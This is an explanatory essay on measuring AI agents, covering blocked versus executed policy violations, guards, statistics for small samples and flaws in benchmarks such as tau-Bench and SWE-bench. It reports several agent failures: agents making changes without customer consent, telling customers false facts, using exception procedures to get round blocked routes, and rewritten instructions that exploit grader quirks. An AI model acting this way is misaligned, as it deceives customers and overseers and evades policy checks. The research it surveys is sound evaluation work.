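One reason to count blocked attempts is that the agent may later work somewhere without the guard. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a program that turns a written policy into a guard, and tested it on the airline and shop tasks of *τ²-Bench*. They counted the changes that went through and logged the refused attempts separately, so readers can estimate both kinds of rate, here per change instead of per run.

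| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Shop, no guard | Shop, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Attempts refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Executed violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Attempted violation rate | 66.3% | about 67% | 30.8% | about 31% |

The last row is calculated from the counts above it, assuming every refusal stopped a violation. For the guarded airline agent, that gives (3 + 226) / (116 + 226), or 67%. This is approximate because the guard wrongly refused some cabin upgrades and agents sometimes retry a refused call. Still, the airline agent's executed rate fell by a factor of 26, while its attempted rate barely changed. A company that read only the executed rate might conclude that the agent had learned the policy and no longer needed the guard.

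Attempts also matter because guards make mistakes. If an agent makes *n* forbidden attempts a month and the guard misses a fraction *m* of them, about *n* × *m* get through. With 1,000 attempts and a miss rate of 1%, that is 10 violations a month, and halving the attempts would halve the violations. The number of attempts has no effect on the outcome only if the guard blocks all of them.

An agent's attempts behind a guard only imperfectly predict what it would do without one. In Dhuri's experiment, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs without the gate (16%), while agents attempted them in 5 of 90 runs with it (6%). The gate may not have caused the difference, since the groups also had different instruction files and the numbers are small. But in six of the gated runs, the gate removed a planted instruction from the service's reply, so the agents never saw it.

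The attempted rate can also help diagnose a weak model, as the impossible repair orders did in Aftershock, but a high rate can have other causes. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in computer systems with tightened permissions. On tasks affected by the restrictions, failed runs contained 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. The paper reports this as an association, and causation could run in either direction, since an agent that can't finish a task may keep trying. Blocked actions also appeared in 67.8% of runs on tasks that the restrictions made impossible, compared with 14.4% on unaffected tasks. Before blaming the model, a developer should check whether the task left it a permitted way to succeed.

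### Near misses in aviation

Industries where accidents are rare but severe have long recorded near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they can reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt.

In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. According to *Plane Crash*, radio station WFDD's report on the investigation, the airport had 944,179 commercial flight operations between October 2021 and December 2024, and 15,214 events in which a commercial plane and a helicopter came close to each other. In 85 of these events, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

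A count of collisions between planes and helicopters there would have been zero for that period. The near misses were a warning, but warnings help only if someone acts on them. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the Federal Aviation Administration had data on repeated close encounters but neither analysed them sufficiently nor took timely action. The NTSB included the failure to review helicopter routes and available data in the accident's probable cause.

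Blocked attempts are similar to near misses between aircraft, but a guard that stops a forbidden refund has worked as intended, and the agent may repeat the attempt a thousand times without harm. Two aircraft that pass within 200 feet of each other may have avoided a collision only by luck. A blocked attempt is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the 85 closest encounters, unless the guard is unreliable or the agent may find a way around it. Agents do sometimes look for one, and in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) they most often broke rules by misusing a procedure meant for exceptions after the normal route was blocked.

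Agents' near misses are easier to study than people's. Recording people's near misses usually depends on somebody filing a report, and many never do. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the previous year, only 30.8% had formally reported one. Software can log every attempt automatically, unless the developer puts a guard in front of the log that deletes the attempts it blocks, as the guard in Aftershock would have done.

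### Right results reached the wrong way

An outcome score can mislead too, because it may leave out something that matters.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for airline agents that skipped a required check but still got the right result. For example, a customer says they booked a flight this morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the cancellation is allowed and the database ends up correct. Such cases made up 8% to 17% of the successful runs that changed the database, depending on the model. The researchers call these near misses too, but nothing caught the mistakes, which were harmless because the customer happened to be honest.

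A guard that checks each action doesn't necessarily reduce how often an agent skips a required lookup and still succeeds by luck. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measured the share of completed changes in successful runs that were made without a required lookup, excluding blocked attempts. For the airline, the share was 25.4% without a guard, 32.5% with one that checked individual actions, and 15.6% when the system guided the agent through the whole procedure.

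Changes that the customer never agreed to are another example. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) measured them under the airline's rule that the agent must describe each change and get an explicit "yes". The simulated customers, instructed to be impatient, answered the first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking" and said yes only if the agent asked again. An agent could therefore complete every task without breaking the rule.

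Concordat is a software library that enforces such rules by withholding tools. The model can use only lookup tools until the customer's latest message contains a yes. The comparison agent had the same policy and all the tools.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
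| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

Concordat's violation counts are zero by construction, because the metric and the library use the same test for whether the customer said yes. That test is crude and would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agents' violations are real evidence, however. Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 unconfirmed changes, and in 47 cases the customer had plainly not agreed.

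The benchmark missed most of these violations. In the first run with Haiku, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks and got full marks in 8 of them, because the customer had wanted that change.

Enforcing the rule may reduce the number of successes, but the evidence is mixed. Concordat passed seven fewer runs than the standard agent with Haiku (*p* = 0.17) and two more tasks with gpt-4.1 (*p* = 0.80), but neither difference is significant. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent transferred the impatient customer to a human, while the standard agent made the change without permission. Before the gpt-4.1 test, Sikaroudi told the Concordat agent to keep asking instead of transferring. This may have helped, but the model also changed, so we can't be sure.

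Withholding tools also hides an agent's disposition more than blocking calls does. In the first Haiku run, the Concordat agent tried only once to make an unconfirmed change, although the same model had made such changes in 13 tasks when it had the tools. Its attempted rate was low because of which tools it could see, so the rate wouldn't carry over to a system that offered all of them. To test how an agent behaves with a tool, an evaluation has to offer it that tool, ideally in a test environment where mistakes harm nobody.

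### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, checked whole conversations from the airline and shop tasks of the original *τ-Bench*. They call a run a corrupt success if the benchmark counts it as a success but the agent did something improper along the way. A success survives their stricter score only if it passes six checks:

- The agent's actions follow the policy.
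- What it tells the customer about the policy is true.
- It reports data from its tools accurately.
- It does what it says it has done.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions.

Each check gives 1 or 0, and the researchers multiply all six by the benchmark's own result, so one failed check turns a success into a zero. Each model did every task four times.

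| Tasks | Model | Success | Success with all checks passed | Succeeded all four times | Same, with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Shop | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Shop | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
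| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with more than three quarters of Mistral's. In the shop, Mistral beats Kimi on ordinary success but falls behind it on the stricter score, which applies the checks.

GPT-5 judged the conversations, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% of them. This is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms in the airline runs. The check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, or whether it was more lenient with GPT-5's conversations.

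Many of these violations are bad results for a customer, but the database doesn't record them. In one run, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m., so the customer would have arrived six hours early. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account and saw that it was a regular one, but still described the customer as a Gold member when handing the case to a human colleague, who might then have paid compensation that the customer wasn't due. These were bad outcomes as well as failures of procedure, but the benchmark defined the outcome too narrowly to count them.

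Other violations are less serious. The list for Kimi includes a correct-sounding statement about cancellation made without citing the policy, and an unnecessary transfer to a human. These lower the score as much as an invented departure time does, because any failed check gives zero. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by their risk. Without weights, Mistral's score of 0.16 in the shop doesn't mean that it served 84% of its customers badly.

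The benchmark can also be at fault. In one airline task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the customer a new booking instead. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed only because of this accident, since a new booking would have made the database differ from the answer key.

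### When following a rule is part of the outcome

A rule is a proxy if the agent could break it, with everything else turning out the same, and nobody would have a legitimate complaint. If somebody would, following the rule is part of the outcome. A customer has a legitimate complaint if the agent changes their booking without their consent, even if they would have agreed. So does a shopper whose order history the agent shows to a stranger. Nobody in Aftershock's city has a complaint about a repair order that the engine refused.

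Rules that require a check are usually proxies for good outcomes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that got full marks although it didn't look up the reservation again after cancelling it. If the cancellation went through, the customer lost nothing. But tools sometimes fail without an error message, so skipping the check will eventually leave a customer with a flight they thought they had cancelled. Following such a rule does improve outcomes, but the improvement shows up only over many runs, or in tests where the tool fails or the customer lies.

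A blocked attempt should count against the agent, but usually not against the deployed system. When a guard stops an unauthorised cancellation, the customer keeps their booking, so the attempt doesn't belong in the system's score. Developers still need it in the agent's score when they choose a model or decide whether they can remove the guard. A blocked attempt should count against the system too if it does harm even when it fails, for instance by using up a turn the agent needed.

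If following a rule is part of the outcome, a run that breaks it shouldn't count as a success. Scoring runs this way can change whether a safeguard appears to help or hurt. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tested layers of protection that limited which data an agent could see and change. With all the layers in place, the share of requests the agent fulfilled fell from 75.1% to 66.2%, but the share it fulfilled without improperly exposing or changing data rose from 21.8% to 63.0%.

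The result then depends on the exact wording of the rule, so a shop has to decide what a customer's "yes" covers before it can tell whether a guard helped. In the shop tasks that Yu, Kim and Choi ran, 52 of the 239 successes without a guard contained a violation if the customer must say yes to each change separately. Under that rule, their guard left ordinary success roughly where it was (52.4% without it, 50.2% with it) but raised success without violations from 41.0% to 47.8%. If one yes can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, most of the 52 violations disappear, success without violations is 47.1% even without the guard, and the guard adds less than a percentage point.

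## Can statistics show that a win means nothing?

Even after a developer has decided what to count, a better score can mean nothing. The gain may be luck, in which case it will shrink or disappear with more runs. Or it may be a real change in the metric that doesn't affect the outcome, in which case it will recur on every run, as the guard's effect on Aftershock's conformance rate would have. A statistical test on the metric can detect luck, but it can't show whether the gain affects the outcome, because it uses only data on the metric.

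### A gain of 16 lives that disappeared

In Aftershock's ordinary disasters, the agents resolve about 96% of incidents, which leaves little room for changes to save more lives. Ademolu therefore used the simulator's harshest setting, where each shared pool holds only two units and about as many people die as survive. Ademolu tested the society of agents, which uses an auction, on the same disasters as the "swarm", the five small models without the auction.

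| Worlds | Society's average advantage in lives | 95% confidence interval | Sign test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +16.2 | +3.2 to +29.6 | *p* = 0.375 | 0.57 |
| 11 | +4.7 | −4.0 to +14.7 | *p* = 1.0 | 0.15 |

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

After five worlds, the interval excluded zero and Ademolu's software printed "credible improvement". The result also had a plausible explanation, since the society had saved between 63 and 72 lives in every world, while the swarm had saved only 39 and 32 in two of them. But the sign test was far from significant, so Ademolu added six more worlds, and the swarm won four of them. The two averages in the table imply that the society saved about 5 fewer lives than the swarm in the new worlds. The society's range also widened to between 32 and 80.

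The first interval was probably too narrow. It was a bootstrap interval, made by repeatedly resampling the observed differences, and five differences are too few to show reliably how much worlds vary. Ademolu calculated that confirming an advantage of 4.7 lives would take about 88 worlds. At the usual 80% power, this implies that the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of about 16 lives across worlds. With that variation, a standard t-interval for the first five worlds would have run from about −4 to +36, which includes zero.

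A developer who responds to an unclear result by adding runs until the test gives the result they want will sometimes "confirm" an effect that doesn't exist. This is less of a worry here because the extra worlds went against the result that Ademolu wanted. The eleven worlds don't show that the auction is useless under scarcity, because the interval still includes a gain of 14 lives.

Automatic optimisation makes the problem worse because it repeatedly selects for lucky scores. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that keep rewriting an agent's instructions and retain the versions that score higher. In 16 such runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers tested the same versions eight times per task instead of once, the gains fell to between −3.2 and +0.4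 points.

### Why pairing saves runs

Ademolu estimated that detecting a gain of 10 lives would take about 45 seeds without pairing and about 10 with it. Pairing reduces the number of seeds needed because, as found earlier, 79% of the variance in lives saved comes from the disaster and 21% from the model's randomness.

Let *V* be the variance of the number of lives saved in one run. If a developer runs each version on its own set of *n* worlds, each average has a variance of *V*/*n*, and the difference between the averages has a variance of

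2*V* / *n*.

Now suppose both versions run on the same *n* worlds, and a hard world costs both of them the same number of lives. Subtracting one result from the other then removes the world's share of the variance, and leaves

2 × 0.21*V* / *n*.

The paired test therefore reaches the same precision with 0.21 times as many worlds, or about 10 instead of 45 (0.21 × 45 = 9.45).

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives a general version of this result. If the two versions' results on the same seeds have a correlation of *ρ* and similar variances, *r* paired runs estimate the difference between them about as precisely as *r*/(1 − *ρ*) independent runs. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative. Sharma tested this on a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds.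 The income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039 on average. The paired analysis gave a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero, while treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to +0.018, which includes it.

Ten worlds is a best case for Aftershock, because the worlds that are hard for one version aren't always hard for another. The swarm collapsed in two disasters that the society handled well, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove such differences. At the harsh setting's standard deviation of 16 lives, detecting a 10-life gain would take about 20 pairs.

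Pairing also doesn't remove the model's own randomness, which only more runs can average out. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. At the typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, because halving the effect quadruples the runs needed. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes its output repeatable, didn't eliminate the variation.

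### What five worlds can show

The sign test counts how many worlds each version won, regardless of the margin. If the two versions don't differ, each world is like a fair coin toss, so five worlds have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of winners. The two-sided p-value is the share of those sequences at least as lopsided as the observed result, in either direction.

| Result | Sequences at least as lopsided | *p* |
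|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 of 32 | 0.0625 |
| 4 to 1 | 12 of 32 | 0.375 |
| 3 to 2 | 32 of 32 | 1.0 |

The 12 sequences in the second row are the two in which all five worlds go the same way and the ten in which one world goes against the other four.

With only five worlds, a result can therefore never reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test, however good the new version is. Six wins out of six would reach it (2/64, or 0.03). With eleven worlds, one version has to win at least ten.

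In Ademolu's test of the written playbook, an early run on a single seed suggested that agents saved fewer lives with the playbook (96) than without it (113). The later test on five paired seeds, where conformance rose by 0.156 and lives saved by 3.8, suggests that this loss was noise. Conformance rose on all five seeds, but the gain is not conclusive because its p-value is 0.0625. The stronger infrastructure model's conformance gain has the same p-value.

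That is a poor reason to doubt that the playbook raised conformance. The sign test doesn't use the size of the gain, and the gain of 0.156 is more than twice the width of the band, 0.85 to 0.92, in which Ademolu says the society's rate normally varies. A test that used the sizes might well have given a much smaller p-value. But a developer who has chosen the sign test and a threshold of 0.05 can't call five wins out of five significant.

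The sign test ignores the size of each win, which is an advantage when one world dominates the average, as in Aftershock's headline result. The society saved an average of 27.6 more lives than the swarm in the ordinary disasters, a figure Ademolu had advertised as +28. Nearly two thirds of the total came from one world, where the society saved 88 more lives. In the other four, it saved an average of 12.5 more. The society won four worlds and tied one. The sign test drops ties, so the result is 4 to 0, with a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125.

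Ademolu kept the claim that the auction "reliably helps" but warned that the size of the benefit is uncertain. Estimating it precisely would take about 25 seeds. "Reliably" still seems too strong for a p-value of 0.125, especially since the advantage disappeared in the harsh setting.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

The p-value of 1.0 for the stronger infrastructure model's effect on lives is weak evidence of no effect, because a sign test on five worlds would often give the same result even if there were an effect. The test gives this p-value when the worlds split 3 to 2 in either direction, which happens 62.5% of the time if there is no difference and no ties. If the stronger model instead saved 5 more lives per run on average, and the differences followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 16, a 3-to-2 split would still happen about 55% of the time.

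*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains how an equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, although no test can show that it is exactly zero. The developer chooses a margin *m*, the smallest effect worth caring about. One test then checks whether the data rule out a gain of *m* or more, and another does the same for a loss that large. If both tests succeed at the 0.05 level, the developer can treat the two versions as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

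An ordinary significance test checks for a difference, while an equivalence test checks whether any difference is smaller than a chosen margin, so a result can pass both, one or neither. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, the results for four models pass both. Their scores in the two languages differed by a statistically significant amount, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the chosen margin was 10. With a margin of 4 points, a gap of 4.8 could not have counted as equivalent. The results from Aftershock's eleven harsh worlds fail the ordinary test and pass the equivalence test only if the margin is very wide, so they are inconclusive.

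The margin should come from the decision that depends on the result. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, for example, what result would change clinical practice. The stronger infrastructure model adds 1.3 cents to each run, so the margin would be the smallest number of extra lives that would make a user pay the difference. The developer should choose the margin before looking at the data, because almost any result counts as "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough.

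The standard primer on the method, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number of pairs a test needs if the true difference is zero:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β/2</sub>)² × (*SD* / *m*)²

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 and *z*<sub>β/2</sub> is 1.282. The 20% chance of failure is halved because either of the two tests can fail.

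The standard deviation for the stronger model isn't known. Results from the harsh setting suggest it is 16 lives. If Ademolu's estimate of 10 paired seeds assumed 80% power, it implies a standard deviation of about 11 lives. That figure may be closer to the true value, since the upgrade changes only one of the six agents.

| Margin | Worlds needed if *SD* = 11 | Worlds needed if *SD* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
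| ±10 lives | 11 | 22 |
| ±5 lives | 42 | 88 |
| ±2 lives | 260 | 549 |

Solving the formula for the margin shows that five worlds give 80% power only if the margin is at least about 14 lives in the first case and 21 in the second, or slightly more after correcting for the small sample. A change of 14 lives in about 104 is too large to call negligible.

A useful test would have been affordable, though. Running each version once costs 9.5 cents in total, so running them in 88 worlds would cost about $8. Ademolu's whole measurement campaign for the auction cost $1.41.

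Elsewhere in AI, researchers often claim equivalence without stating a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also compressed one model in two ways, and the two versions scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet the first version alone was right on 9.1% of the problems, and the second alone on 8.5%. In Aftershock, the average could likewise stay flat while some worlds improved and others got worse.

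Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems in that case, but this is too few for the stated 80% power. Singh's formula leaves each of the two tests with a 20% chance of failing, so both succeed only 60% of the time. The formula Lakens gives would require about 3,800 problems.

An equivalence test can show that a win on a metric came with no meaningful change in outcomes. If conformance goes up and a large enough test shows that the effect on lives was smaller than 5 in either direction, the developer knows that the gain brought no benefit that large. But the test has to use data on lives, and the noise in those data is what made conformance attractive to measure in the first place.

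### Why proxies pass significance tests easily

Whether a change reaches significance depends on its size relative to the noise. The playbook's effect on the conformance rate was about twice that rate's normal variation. Its effect on lives was 3.8, against a standard deviation of 23.6 across runs of the society. A developer who tests both will therefore nearly always get a clear result for conformance and an unclear one for lives, whether or not the playbook saves anyone.

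Developers choose proxies partly because they are sensitive. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) states that sensitivity is the goal of a proxy because the main outcome is noisy and slow to react. Netflix can measure subscriber retention at the end of an experiment, but most product changes affect it too little to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains that such companies therefore also use more sensitive measures, such as how much people use the service.

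In Chou's simulation, with 10,000 users in each group, a typical effect on the proxy is about 14 times its standard error, while a typical effect on the outcome is less than twice its standard error. The proxy's ratio doesn't depend on the correlation between the two effects, which Chou varied from 0 to 1, so a proxy unrelated to the outcome would pass significance tests as easily as a perfectly correlated one.

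The most sensitive metrics may be the least relevant. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. Metrics that more often showed statistically significant changes tended to follow the long-term outcome less closely. The short-term value of the outcome itself was the least sensitive metric and followed the long-term value most closely.

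Some of that closeness may come from chance differences between the groups of users. If one group happens to be unusually active, its short-term and long-term figures will both be high even when the change being tested did nothing. The trade-off isn't absolute. Zito and colleagues combined metrics into proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the main outcome and consistently moved in the same direction. They could do this only because they had also measured the outcome in hundreds of past experiments.

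Chou proposes using a weighted average of the proxy and the outcome. The weight on the outcome grows with the size of the experiment, and in an infinitely large one the proxy gets no weight. Estimating the weights requires past experiments, which a developer with five worlds and one new metric doesn't have.

The same temptation exists with agents, because it is easier to measure precisely whether a coding agent runs a test after editing a file than whether it solves the task. In a preliminary analysis, Zeng and colleagues found that the rates of one kind of behaviour check had 13 to 57 times less noise than pass-or-fail results. They recommend such checks for diagnosis, but warn that instructions that make an agent pass more checks may not make it solve more tasks.

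Zeng and colleagues also found large, repeatable gains that did not reflect a better agent. On some benchmarks, rewriting an agent's instructions had raised scores by 10 to 40 points, far more than noise could explain. The researchers reviewed each new instruction and added only the most suspicious one to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, that one instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically exploited a quirk of the grading, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format.

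The researchers then fixed the graders, for instance by having them judge an answer's meaning instead of its form, and scored the same agents again. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. On several benchmarks the original agent now scored so high that it had little room to improve, so the old graders had been marking correct answers wrong. More runs with the old graders would only have given a more precise estimate of the 17.6-point gain.

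## How often do agent scores overstate the work done?

Graders can give agents credit for work they didn't do, although a grader that accepts only one answer format gives them too little credit. Auditors look for undeserved credit by rechecking runs that a benchmark has already scored, using closer scrutiny. Their estimates range from about 5% of tasks to about half of all successes, partly because they use different standards. Some require the right final state, others a patch that a software project would accept, and others an honest attempt at the task.

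### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks. The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

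They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on outcome validity, seven failed on task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The researchers then measured how much some of the flaws mattered.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| *τ-Bench*, airline tasks | Empty responses pass tasks that are impossible on purpose | 38% for doing nothing |
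| SWE-Lancer | An agent can pass without resolving any task | Up to 100% for no work |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs miss many wrong programs | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader matches text answers badly | 5.2% too high |

The airline tasks come from the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. In some of them, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks without looking anything up or telling the customer anything. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

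The GPT-4o agent presumably completed some tasks that needed a booking or a refund, whereas the empty agent can pass only where nothing should change. But nobody can tell from the 35% alone how much of it took any skill.

The flaw also affects how to interpret results from the guard that Reddy and colleagues built for the airline. When the guard stops a forbidden cancellation, the database stays unchanged, so the grader can count a success even if the agent then gives the customer a poor explanation. Preventing the cancellation still benefits the airline, but it is less certain that the customer was served well.

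Other researchers have since corrected much of the benchmark. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops the 24 airline tasks that Princeton HAL lists as flawed and keeps the other 26. In *SABER*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) re-audited the airline and shop tasks and released a repaired set. In March 2026 the maintainers of the benchmark by Barres and colleagues released τ³-bench, a new version with corrected tasks. According to its project page, *tau2 bench*, it includes more than 75 fixes based on the *SABER* audit.

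Most of these repairs deal with wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and vague instructions. Credit for doing nothing is harder to remove, because an unchanged database is the correct result when the airline must refuse a request. The grader in *τ²-Bench* also checks whether the agent gave the customer any necessary information, but an agent could still pass by staying silent on tasks that require none.

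### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass with the patch, and the others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

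In a real project, a patch must pass tests and also satisfy a maintainer, who reads it and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models and covered 95 issues. METR's 2025 comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

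The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, to measure how strict and consistent they were. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

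| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After the adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

METR reports the two gaps as averages over the models, and the percentages in the table follow from them. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

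There is clearly a gap, but its exact size is uncertain because the adjustment relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points.

The maintainers rejected some patches for bad style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Minor style objections don't seem to drive the results, which were about the same when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

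The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. But a score of 60% on the benchmark doesn't mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues.

Benchmark gains can also fail to carry over to code that maintainers would merge. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. For many issues, Opus 4 passed tests that the earlier model had failed, but its code was bad. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only three more than Opus 4. Its main improvement was in code quality, which the test score didn't reflect. These are small numbers from one benchmark.

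The error is much smaller when only incorrect patches count, and not correct but badly written ones that a maintainer might reject. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. Even that was enough to make 24% of the top 50 positions on the benchmark's leaderboard wrong.

### Tests that reject good work, and remembered answers

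Scores on SWE-bench Verified can also be too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, imports a function by a specific name, so a working fix fails if it uses a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't include.

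The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where bad tests would be most common. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If an agent could pass none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so little room was left to measure progress. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

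Some models still passed these nearly impossible problems, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one case the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The projects are public, so their fixes end up in training data. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced the original fix or the wording of the issue for some problems.

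That shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points they gained from it, and OpenAI gives no estimate. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, and it has stopped reporting the score. If that is right, more exposure raises the score without helping a customer who wants new code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

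If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. With the engineers' count, it is at least 14%. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the most common problem on 9.4% of tasks. Others may be lucky guesses or remembered answers, and the score alone can't be used to tell any of these from skill.

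### What a benchmark claims to measure

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks, many of which are said to measure something abstract like "reasoning".

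A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified falls short as a measure of resolving software issues, because maintainers care about readable code and the tests don't check for it. Its content is fine for measuring whether an agent can make those tests pass, but few people outside the field would pay for that.

Another part is agreement with other tests of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together and be less closely related to scores for other abilities. This pattern makes it more believable that the benchmarks measure a real shared ability and not only their own quirks.

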